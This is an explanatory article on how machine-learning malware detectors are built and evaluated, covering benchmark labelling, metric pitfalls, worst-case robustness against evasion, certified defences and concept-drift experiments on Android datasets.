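# Testing malware detectors against evasion, and why accuracy on fixed benchmarks overstates security

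## How malware detectors are built and scored

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance by encrypting a victim's files for ransom or by giving an outsider control of the machine. A malware detector is a program that labels a file or a running process as malicious or benign. Older antivirus products did this mainly with signatures, which are hand-written rules that each recognise a small group of known malicious files. Signatures work poorly on new malware, and most antivirus vendors have for years seen at least two million new malicious files a month, as Nguyen, Raff and colleagues report in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021). Machine learning is appealing because it can help with new files. A classifier learns from a large set of labelled examples what separates malware from benign software, or goodware,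 and then scores files outside that set.

The most widely used public tests cover Windows programs, which come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with headers that the operating system uses to load the program, followed by sections that hold its code, text, images and other data.

### Reading a file and watching it run

A static detector analyses a file without running it. A behavioural detector classifies a program by its trace, the sequence of actions the program takes as it runs, such as opening files and starting other processes. The trace can come from a sandbox, an artificial environment that analysts set up for the purpose, or from an endpoint, a user's or organisation's own machine.

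Static detection is quick and can stop a malicious file before it runs, but malware authors can disguise a program's code so that little of it is readable until then. Running the program in a sandbox and watching what it does avoids this problem, but Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, give three reasons for not using this method. Sandboxes need a lot of computing power. Some malware detects the sandbox and hides its malicious behaviour. Even when it doesn't, the sandbox may differ from the machines the malware was meant for.

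Commercial products use both methods in sequence. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the usual order from vendors' public documentation. Blocklists and signatures come first because they make few mistakes. Static classifiers then check the remaining files. If neither stage reaches a verdict and the user opens the file, a behavioural detector on the endpoint watches the program run. By then an infection may already have begun, so this last stage can only limit the damage, for example by quarantining the file. A sandbox cannot replace this detector, because the user would have to wait while the file ran there first.

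### The two main static designs

One way to build a static classifier is to decide in advance which properties of a file matter. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides the standard list, along with a dataset and a baseline classifier. Its software extracts eight groups of features. Five come from parsing the PE format: general facts such as file size, header fields, imported system functions, exported functions, and section properties. The other three need no parsing. They are counts of each byte value, a measure of how random the bytes look in different parts of the file, and statistics on readable text.

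The software then turns all this into a row of 2,351 numbers. Because there is no limit to the number of possible imported function names, the software assigns each name to one of a fixed number of bins. The classifier is a set of 100 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, and training adds the trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by those before it. Together, the trees produce a single score for the file.

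The other design skips the list and gives a neural network the raw bytes. Raff and colleagues introduced the best-known example, MalConv. They argued that malware often breaks the rules of the file format, which makes parsing it laborious, and that hand-chosen features need upkeep as malware authors change their habits. MalConv reads up to about two million bytes and works in four steps:

1. A table replaces each byte value with a short list of numbers fixed in training. Byte 65 has no more in common with byte 66 than with byte 200, and feeding in the raw values would imply that it did.
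2. 128 filters pass over the file in blocks of 500 bytes, each responding to some pattern.
3. The network keeps only the strongest response of each filter, wherever in the file it occurred. This matters because a PE file's contents can sit in almost any order without a change in what the program does.
4. A final stage turns the 128 surviving numbers into one score.

Anderson and Roth compared the two designs on the same files. Training MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors. Training the trees took three hours on a 2015 laptop, after 20 hours of preparing the features. With 1% of benign files wrongly flagged, the trees caught 98.2% of the malware and MalConv caught 97.3%. In *EXE-Bench* (2026), Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same data, and the trees and MalConv both scored 0.99 out of 1 on the ordinary test set.

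Newer detectors mostly vary these designs rather than replace them. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) follows the development of raw-byte detectors from MalConv to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Ponte and colleagues also include certifiable detectors, which take a majority vote over many altered or partial copies of a file to prove that certain small changes cannot alter the verdict. Other researchers give language models decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of a program's source, with mixed results so far. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, cite a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 80.1% of files correctly from such code, while a tree-based classifier labelled 98.5% correctly. Their own system does far better than Gemini did in that test, but it trains decision trees on a language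 model's output instead of just asking the model for a verdict.

### Benchmark datasets and where their labels come from

A benchmark is a fixed collection of files that lets researchers compare detectors on equal terms. It has a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which the researchers hold back. Held-out accuracy is any score measured on the test set. For each file, the benchmark usually gives a digital fingerprint, the date it was first seen, the extracted features and a label. It seldom includes the benign programs themselves, because copyright law prevents sharing them.

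Programs are harder to label than photographs, because even a trained analyst may need a long time to establish what a program does, and these datasets contain millions of files. Researchers therefore use the verdicts of antivirus products through VirusTotal, a website that passes each submitted file to more than 70 antivirus scanners, according to its own *How it works*. VirusTotal reports how many engines flagged the file but gives no overall verdict. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of Android apps, gives the example of a file flagged by 34 of 72 engines. Researchers then choose a VirusTotal threshold, the number of engines that must flag a file before they call it malware.

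Researchers have no settled threshold for how many engines must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, surveyed 115 papers and found that 50 required only one engine, while two required 40. In 104 of the papers, researchers checked the verdicts only once, which is risky because verdicts change. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year, and over half of the verdict changes were reversed almost immediately, typically the next day. They also found groups of engines whose verdicts change together, so five detections may amount to fewer than five independent verdicts.

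A benchmark score measures agreement with a consensus of antivirus products. If every engine misses a malicious file, the file is either left out of the dataset or labelled benign, and a classifier that flags it gets no credit. Requiring many engines to flag a file before it counts as malware also tends to select the malware that is easiest to recognise, which can raise scores.

Three datasets dominate the work on Windows files:

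- **EMBER (2018)** holds features from 1.1 million files. Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 engines flagged it and benign only if none did, and they called the result relatively "easy" for that reason. They later added a harder release with files from 2018, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still relies on a classifier trained on it.
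- **SOREL-20M (2020)** covers nearly 20 million files, 4.2 million of them for testing. Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, built it because scores on EMBER had almost hit the ceiling and its test set was too small to measure rare false alarms. Their labels draw on several sources and internal checks, not just a count of VirusTotal engines.
- **EMBER2024** contains 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained on 52 weeks of files and tested on the following twelve. They required five unrelated engines for a malicious label and none for a benign one, and they added a small "challenge set" of malware that every engine had missed at first.

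### Scores and thresholds

A classifier gives each file a numerical score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The threshold in use is called the operating point, and researchers usually state it as a false positive rate. For example, "94% detection at 1%" means that the detector flags 94% of malicious files and 1% of benign ones.

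*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) found no consensus on how many false positives are tolerable. Most papers that addressed the question reported rates between 0.1% and 1%, whereas commercial products had passed tests with fewer than 20 false positives in over a million files. Nguyen and colleagues put the limit for products in use at 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. At 0.001%, a detector could produce only one false positive on the 100,000 benign files in the original EMBER test set, which is why the size of the test set matters so much.

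Nguyen and colleagues also found that many researchers mistakenly set the threshold on the test set itself, so that the false positive rate came out exactly as intended. Nobody can do this in practice, because future files are unknown. The sound procedure is to set the threshold on a separate validation set and report whatever false positive rate results on the test set. Basciano and colleagues did this, aiming for 1% and getting 1.45%.

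Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and it is what an analyst working through a queue of alarms experiences. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The harmonic mean stays low if either ingredient is low, so a detector cannot earn a good F1 score by flagging everything.

These measures all depend on one threshold. To summarize performance across all thresholds, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate, which gives the ROC curve, and report the area under it. This area, the ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate.

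ROC AUC gives little weight to the only false positive rates at which a malware product can operate, those below 1%. That part of the curve makes up only a hundredth of the total area, so a detector could catch nothing there and still score up to 0.99. Two versions of the detector that Basciano and colleagues built have nearly identical ROC AUCs, 0.9946 and 0.9943, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% the first catches 59% of the malware and the second 47%. For this reason, *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022) uses the detection rate at a fixed 1% false positive rate to judge detectors under realistic conditions.

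### Why half the alarms can be wrong

The detection rate looks only at malicious files and the false positive rate only at benign ones. Neither changes when the mix of the two changes, provided the files themselves are of the same sort, as *Echelon* (2021) notes. Precision does change, and by a lot. If *p* is the share of files that are malicious, then:

precision = (*p* × detection rate) ÷ (*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

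The classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained on EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose it scans two sets of 100,000 files, one with 1,000 malicious files and the other with 50,000.

| | 1% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 945 | 47,240 |
| Benign files wrongly flagged | 990 | 500 |
| Precision | 49% | 99% |
| F1 score | 0.64 | 0.97 |
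| Accuracy (share of all files labelled correctly) | 99.0% | 96.7% |

When 1% of the files are malware, about half the alarms are wrong, even though the detector hasn't changed. Its accuracy rises, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate on the same files.

The 1% column is much closer to ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues cite a ratio of about 80 benign files to each malicious one on a network, and *AI ATAC 1* (2023), an evaluation of commercial detectors, assumes in its cost estimates that 1.16% of files are malicious. By contrast, the EMBER and EMBER2024 test sets are half malware. Stefan Axelsson described the same problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, in intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field is still unclear about what counts as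 a low false alarm rate. Unlike ROC AUC, PR AUC depends on the proportion of malicious files. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with artificial data containing one positive case per hundred negatives, where the ROC curve looks excellent but precision is too low for many practical uses.

Anyone who knows a detector's detection rate, its false-positive rate and the share of files that are malware can work out its precision. But this calculation assumes that the detection rate, which was measured on a particular set of files, will hold on others. Joyce and colleagues report their classifier's ROC AUC as 0.9949 in one place and 0.9969 in another. The test files had been submitted to VirusTotal within twelve weeks of the end of the training period, and nobody had altered them to evade this classifier. An attacker trying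 to get into a protected network has good reason to make such changes, and neither score measures how well the classifier would detect the resulting files.

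## What theory says a held-out score can and cannot show

A held-out score estimates how well a detector will do on new files, assuming they come from the same distribution as the test files. That distribution is the whole mix of files the researchers sampled from, including the malware families (groups of malicious files that share code or origin), the kinds of goodware, the proportions of each and the period they come from.

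Under that assumption, a detector that flags 9,800 of 10,000 malicious test files has a detection rate of 98%, with a standard error of √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 0.3 points either way, and a million files would narrow it to 0.03 points. But this margin covers only sampling error from one distribution, and it treats the draws as independent. Ten thousand files from a few dozen families provide less information than ten thousand unrelated files, so the true margin is probably wider.

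Ponte and colleagues note that changes in software over time are enough to violate the assumption. An attacker violates it more thoroughly by choosing files because the detector misclassifies them.

### Average and worst-case detection

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, distinguish the average error of a classifier on ordinary inputs from its average error after an adversary has made the most damaging permitted change to each input. The same distinction applies to malware. Let *x* be a malicious file from the distribution, and let *A*(*x*) be the set of files into which an attacker may turn it, including *x* itself. Then:

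- ordinary detection = the detection rate on the files *x* as they are
- worst-case detection = the share of files *x* for which the detector flags every member of *A*(*x*)

Worst-case detection can never exceed ordinary detection, because *x* belongs to *A*(*x*), but it can be far lower. Suppose a detector has 98% ordinary detection, and every malicious file has at least one permitted variant that the distribution never produces. A second detector could give the same answer on every file the distribution does produce, but label one such variant of each malicious file benign. The two detectors would have the same detection and false positive rates on any held-out set drawn from the distribution, however large, but the second would have a worst-case detection of zero. A held-out score of 98% is therefore compatible with any worst-case figure from 0 to 98%.

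Ordinary training can produce this failure unintentionally, as Tsipras and colleagues showed with a simple constructed task. One feature matches the correct label 95% of the time. Many others are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An adversary may shift every feature by a small amount, enough to reverse the weak correlations but too little to disturb the strong feature. Any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ then has worst-case accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% in the worst case. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures, but ordinary training leads to using the weak features because their average is more accurate on unaltered data. More training data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary and worst-case accuracy comes from the data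 distribution itself.

This distribution is invented and doesn't prove that malware data has the same structure, but the two resemble each other. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that many detectors add up evidence from thousands of features, so an attacker can outweigh the malicious evidence in a program by adding benign-looking content.

Worst-case detection also needs a false positive rate beside it, since a program that flags every file would score 100%.

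### Which modified programs count

The worst case depends on what *A*(*x*) contains. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions that define a valid modified program:

- Available transformations: the attacker can make the change automatically, using a stated set of modifications. The set might allow additions but no removals, for example.
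- Preserved semantics: the original and the modified program give the same results on a stated suite of automated tests.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects the modified program would accept it as a believable example of its kind. Checking this usually takes human judgement.
- Robustness to preprocessing: automatic clean-up that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of unused code, does not undo the change.

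All four depend on something the tester must specify. A variant may pass a limited test suite but fail a thorough one, so two testers can honestly report different worst cases for the same detector.

The conditions matter because a classifier works on numbers, while an attacker has to deliver a program. With images this difference hardly exists, since the pixels are the numbers and anyone can set each one independently. With software, many rows of feature values correspond to no working program, and there is generally no way to turn a chosen row back into one. Changing a real program also alters features the attacker didn't intend to change. For instance, adding a call to a system function requires parameters and supporting code, which add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, and they can raise or lower the classifier's score.

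They also proved that a valid program can evade a classifier only if some permitted set of feature values evades it too. The reverse does not follow unless the attacker can set every feature at will, so an experiment that only edits feature values may overstate what attackers can do. But if no permitted feature values evade the classifier, no valid program does either, as long as the permitted values include everything a program change could produce.

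None of the four conditions limits the size of a change. Research on images usually does, because a person is meant to see the same picture afterwards. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that this limit makes no sense for malware because the victim never looks at the bytes, so a large change serves the attacker as well as a small one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, defend a limit on practical grounds. Many attacks make repeated small edits, so the number of edits roughly tracks the effort involved. A byte budget is a reasonable measure of that effort, but attackers can exceed it.

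### Attacks and certificates bound the worst case from opposite sides

Nobody can try every member of *A*(*x*), so testers approach the worst case from two sides. An attack searches *A*(*x*) for a file that the detector labels benign. If the search succeeds, it proves that the detector fails on that file. If it fails, another search might still succeed. Detection under attack, the share of all malicious test files that the detector still flags after modification, is therefore an upper bound on worst-case detection. A certificate is a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the detector's answer on a given file. The share of malicious files that the detector flags and for which it has such a proof is a lower bound. Together:

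certified detection ≤ worst-case detection ≤ detection under attack

Both inequalities hold only if the files and the permitted changes stay the same throughout and the variants are valid. If some of the "successful" variants no longer run, detection under attack can fall below the true worst case and is then no longer an upper bound on it.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, report an upper and a lower bound on worst-case detection for a version of MalConv with a certificate. It flagged 96.8% of 500 malicious files before any attack and 95.8% after an attack with a budget of 10,000 bytes. The certified figure was 95.4%, so worst-case detection on those files lies between 95.4% and 95.8% for that kind of change. Ordinary MalConv fell from 94.2% to 85.0% under the same attack. It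 has no certificate, so its worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 85%, and Gibert and colleagues say their search method was weaker than an existing alternative.

Upper bounds of this sort have often been far too high. Huang and colleagues report that researchers broke six of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 months before the conference took place, and another thirteen soon afterwards. For this reason, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) treats results from stronger attacks as stronger evidence of robustness. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the same weakness in training, where a classifier that learns from the output of one attack often fails against the next. A wide gap between the two bounds may come from a loose proof or a weak attack, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive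 Noise* (2018) acknowledges about its own results.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing bases its certificate on a majority vote over randomly altered copies of a file. Huang and colleagues applied it to MalConv by randomly deleting most of the bytes in each copy.

The proof starts from a simple observation. Suppose that an attacker overwrites *r* bytes and that each byte has a probability *p* of deletion. With probability *p*^*r*, the deletions remove all the overwritten bytes, and what remains is exactly what would have remained of the original file. The attack can therefore change at most a fraction 1 − *p*^*r* of the votes. If a share μ of the votes for the original file was "malicious", the verdict is safe as long as

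μ − (1 − *p*^*r*) ≥ ½

Huang and colleagues extend the argument to insertions and deletions. Their guarantee covers any combination of substitutions, insertions and deletions up to the stated number of bytes, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector and has unlimited computing power. It also covers edits that would break the program, so it is stricter than it needs to be. Because the detector estimates μ from a sample of copies, the certificate holds only with a chosen high probability.

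The formula also shows why these certificates are small. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, even a unanimous vote protects against no more than 138 changed bytes. The median certificate in the experiment was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file. Accuracy on unmodified files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing, and each certificate took on the order of 1,000 runs of the classifier. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. On a second collection of files, from VirusTotal, smoothing lowered accuracy to 86.9% and gave a median certificate of only 68 bytes. Requiring fewer votes for a malicious verdict raised the median for malicious files in the first collection to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. It also weakened the guarantees for benign files, but attackers have little reason to disguise those as malware.

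Whether 128 bytes is a lot depends on the comparison. Huang and colleagues ran a set of signature rules used in industry and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. Gibert and colleagues reply that published attacks on machine-learning detectors usually change thousands of bytes, which is the more relevant comparison for a classifier such as MalConv. They also attacked a deletion-smoothed MalConv with a budget of 10,000 bytes, and its detection rate fell to 73.8%, below that of the undefended version. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they deleted only 3% of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9%, and at 3% the formula certifies no changes. *AdaptDel* (2025) develops the deletion method further, mainly for text.

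### Voting by chunks

Gibert and colleagues get much larger certificates by narrowing the kind of change they cover. Their detector cuts a file into consecutive chunks of equal size, classifies each chunk separately and takes the majority verdict. An attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch of *b* bytes can touch at most Δ = ⌈*b* ÷ chunk size⌉ + 1 chunks. Each chunk that changes sides takes a vote from "malicious" and gives one to "benign", so the verdict is certain to survive if

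malicious votes ≥ benign votes + 2Δ

For inserted content, a margin of Δ is enough, because the original chunks keep their votes and the attacker can only add new ones. This requires the detector to first pad the headers and each section to a whole number of chunks, since an insertion would otherwise shift everything after it into different chunks.

Suppose a file of 512,000 bytes is split into chunks of 512, with 900 votes for malicious and 100 for benign. The rule allows Δ to reach 400, so the verdict stays the same if an attacker overwrites any continuous stretch of up to 204,288 bytes, about 40% of the file. But the guarantee no longer applies after 401 single-byte changes, each in a different chunk. Huang and colleagues made a related objection to an earlier chunk-based detector, arguing that most published attacks aren't confined to one patch. The later version partly addresses this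 by covering insertions and several patches at once, though each extra patch uses up more of the margin.

The certified accuracy of MalConv with 512-byte chunks was as follows, with the size of the change given as a share of the original file:

| Size of change | Overwritten content | Inserted content |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
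| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

The zeros follow from the voting rule, because whoever controls half the chunks controls the vote, however good the classifier is. These certificates involve no sampling, so they hold with certainty. They also take little computation, since the detector reads each chunk once. Accuracy on unmodified files was about two points lower than that of the undefended and randomly smoothed detectors. The experiment excluded files over one megabyte.

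Users also cannot choose a certifiable detector's false positive rate unless its design includes an adjustable threshold. Ponte and colleagues set their other detectors to a 1% false positive rate but left the certifiable ones at a plain majority vote, because moving the threshold might invalidate the proof. Huang and colleagues build an adjustable threshold into theirs.

### A certificate for feature values

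Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply smoothing to the EMBER features instead of the raw bytes. Their detector makes 50 copies of a file's feature values, sets some groups of features to zero in each, adds random noise to others and takes a majority vote. From the votes it calculates, at 99.9% confidence, a lower limit *p* on the probability of the majority verdict. The certified radius is then

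*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The claim is that no set of feature values within a straight-line distance *R* of the original can change the verdict.

We can conclude much less about programs from this than from the byte certificates. In Giri and colleagues' worked example, *R* is about 0.23. File size is one of the EMBER features, and Giri and colleagues describe no rescaling. Without rescaling, adding a single byte would move a program by at least 1, well outside the radius. The proof also has a gap. The formula is for a method that adds normally distributed noise to every input value, and they do not show that it still holds when the detector zeroes some groups and adds noise to only part of the rest.

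The experiments by Giri and colleagues are encouraging but provide little evidence about the worst case. Smoothing did not reduce accuracy on unmodified files (99.81%, against 99.75% for the ordinary classifier). Rewriting malware with a tool that preserves its behaviour barely affected either detector, and the ordinary classifier still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files. The detectors differed greatly only when 40% of the feature groups were also disturbed artificially. The ordinary classifier then caught 84.14% of the malware and the smoothed one 99.60%. However, the smoothed classifier had trained on similar disturbances. The disturbances were also random, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging ones, so these figures are averages over a noisier distribution.

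### Monotone classifiers

A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature value rises. Gimenez and colleagues prove that if an attacker can only make changes that keep each feature the same or raise it, a file that the classifier flags will stay flagged, however large or numerous the changes. For example, an attacker who only adds content to a program cannot reduce the number of functions it imports.

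They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features, so monotonicity is not just one technique among many. But the proof builds the new features from the robust detector's own scores, so it doesn't help find such a detector.

The drawback is that benign evidence, such as a valid signature from a trusted publisher, can no longer lower a file's score. Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code and trained two sets of decision trees on them. The monotone trees had a ROC AUC of 76.2%, against 92.3% for the unconstrained trees. The researchers then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. None succeeded against the monotone trees, and 99.0% of the files also resisted every attack on the unconstrained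 trees. In that test, the constraint raised robustness by one percentage point and lowered ROC AUC by 16 points. However, the monotone trees' 100% follows from a theorem, as long as attackers cannot lower those features, while the unconstrained trees' 99.0% is an upper bound from short attacks.

The guarantee fails if adding content to a file can lower a feature's value. Some EMBER features are proportions, such as the share of a file's bytes that have a given value, and adding other bytes lowers them. On the EMBER features, monotone trees reached a ROC AUC of 92.7% but resisted all eight attacks on only 73.5% of the files.

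Herzog and colleagues reduced the loss in detection performance for Android apps with a detector that keeps only the strongest signal of each kind, so that added features cannot dilute it. F1 still fell from 48.1% to 38.4%. Their guarantee covers only attacks that add features, not those that remove or disguise the malicious ones.

### What Cohen's undecidability result leaves open

A much older limit on malware detection dates from the mid-1980s, when Fred Cohen, who did the first academic research on computer viruses, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the verdict is "not a virus" and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

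The result applies to every detection method, including those not yet invented, and more data or faster computers do not remove this limit. A closely related result also affects testing. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, which is why Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved behaviour through a suite of tests.

Cohen's proof shows that no detector can be right about all possible programs. It doesn't show how often a detector must be wrong, or whether its mistakes would fall on programs anyone would want to write. The proof is consistent with a detector that misses one file in a million and with one that misses half. It also allows one-sided guarantees, since a detector that may raise false alarms can catch every virus by flagging everything. Nor does it conflict with certificates, which prove that a verdict will not change but not that the verdict was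 right. Only measurement can show how many malicious files a detector catches at a tolerable false positive rate, before and after an attacker has changed them.

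## Experiments that change the dates, class ratio and sources of the data

Researchers can check a held-out score by keeping the detector the same and changing the files used to train and test it. Most of these experiments use Android apps, because the public archive AndroZoo holds more than 22 million of them, including benign ones, with dates and often VirusTotal results. The experiments mainly measure the effect of concept drift, the change over time in the files a detector has to classify, which makes its training data out of date. They also show how much a score depends on how researchers assemble the dataset.

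### Training on the past and testing on the future

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2019 conference paper to 259,230 AndroZoo apps from January 2014 to December 2018. The 232,843 goodware apps had no VirusTotal detections, and the 26,387 malicious ones had at least four. It excludes apps with one to three detections. The two detectors in the experiment use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Drebin gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of those present, while DeepDrebin feeds the features to a neural network.

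The usual test is tenfold cross-validation, in which the researcher shuffles the files into ten parts and tests the detector on each part after training it on the other nine. A detector may therefore learn from 2018 apps before classifying 2014 ones. Cross-validation also tends to put some members of every malware family into the training data, and a detector that has seen one variant of a family will often recognise the rest. In practice, detectors also have to classify malware from new families that were not in their training data.

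Kan and colleagues compared cross-validation with three ways of splitting the apps by date, and varied the share of malware in the training and test sets. Each cell gives Drebin's F1 score, then DeepDrebin's.

| Split | Train 10% malware, test 10% | Train 90%, test 10% | Train 10%, test 90% | Train 90%, test 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
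| Test apps both older and newer than training apps | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.92 |
| Goodware and malware from different periods | 0.30 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.39 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Train on the past, test on the future | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.39 | 0.80 / 0.84 |

With 10% malware throughout, Drebin's score falls from 0.85 in cross-validation to 0.47 when it trains on apps from 2014 and classifies apps from the next four years. DeepDrebin's score falls from 0.84 to 0.36. Drift may not explain the whole drop, because cross-validation also trains on about four times as many apps. But Drebin's average monthly score also drops during testing, from 0.75 in the first three months to 0.14 in the last three. The training data is the same throughout, so this decline can only come from the test apps.

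DeepDrebin's F1 of 0.36 is probably too low. Kan and colleagues also report that it produced 4,711 false positives and missed 13,180 malicious apps over the same four years. If about a tenth of the 201,490 test apps were malicious, these counts give an F1 of about 0.45. The same calculation for Drebin gives 0.47, which matches the table.

### Three constraints on the data

Kan and colleagues propose three constraints for a realistic test:

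1. Every training file is older than every test file.
2. In each test period, the goodware and the malware both date from that period. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by system functions that didn't exist when the malware was written.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in ordinary use.

Breaking a constraint makes a score unreliable but doesn't always raise it. Kan and colleagues write that the realistic split gives the worst performance in most cases, yet in their table it has the lowest score in only two of the eight comparisons and ties for lowest in one other. When goodware and malware came from different periods, Drebin scored 0.30, well below its 0.47 on the realistic split.

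The third constraint matters because precision, and with it F1, rises with the share of malware in the test set even if the detector stays the same. By Kan and colleagues' error counts, a version of Drebin trained on 95% malware flagged roughly 71% of the malicious apps and 27% of the benign ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.35 when 10% of the test set is malware. The same rates would give an F1 of about 0.82 at 90% malware.

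A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on a test set with 90% malware and 0.18 on one with 10%. Both detectors reach 0.98 in cross-validation at 90% malware, which is only slightly better than flagging everything.

The 10% malware share is an estimate for Android around 2017. Kan and colleagues based it on industry data (about 6%), a study of app markets (8%), a Google report (6% to 10%) and AndroZoo's figure of 16.3% in 2023. They warn against treating it as universal.

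### Averaging the score over time

A single F1 for four years hides the decline within them, so Kan and colleagues score each month separately and summarise the results as the area under time, or AUT. If *f*(*k*) is the score in period *k* and there are *N* periods, then:

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1 ÷ (*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] ÷ 2, with the sum running from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

A detector with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1. Over the 48 test months, AUT for F1 was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. Drebin's AUT in each of the four years was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so most of the loss came in the first two years.

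Ponte and colleagues object that AUT ignores how many files each period holds. They suggest weighting each period's F1 by its share of the files. Suppose, hypothetically, that a detector has the following results:

| Month | Files | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 75 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.9 |

AUT is ½ × [(0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2 + (0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 2] = 0.60, while the weighted mean is about 0.90. The 75 files of the second month carry half the weight in the AUT, partly because the formula gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others. One unusual month would matter far less over 48 months.

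The weighted mean also has a drawback, because its weights depend on how many files somebody happened to collect from each period. In Ponte and colleagues' data, the last of ten periods holds 18,864 of about 43,500 files, so it accounts for 43% of the score. Neither average estimates the performance users would get unless the collection reflects the files they encounter. Publishing the score and the number of files for each period lets readers calculate both averages.

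### Updating the detector

These figures are for a detector that nobody updates for four years. When Kan and colleagues retrained both detectors every month on all the new apps, which required labelling 201,490 apps, AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, close to their cross-validation scores. Labelling only the 1% of apps on which the detector was least certain raised AUT to 0.63 and 0.65, nearly half the possible gain, with 1,993 labels over four years. An average company could easily label that many, since Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that it can label 80 files a day by hand.

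Changing the proportion of malware in the training data had much less effect on AUT. Raising it from 10% to 55% increased Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.51, but also increased its false positives from 3,201 to 12,053.

### Two datasets that meet the constraints but give different scores

Meeting all three constraints does not make results comparable across datasets. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, both covering 2014 to 2018. Both meet the constraints, and Transcendent matches Kan and colleagues' collection in size, period and VirusTotal threshold. Five detectors all did better on APIGraph. HCC, a neural network that also learns from malware family labels, averaged a yearly AUT of 0.91 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent.

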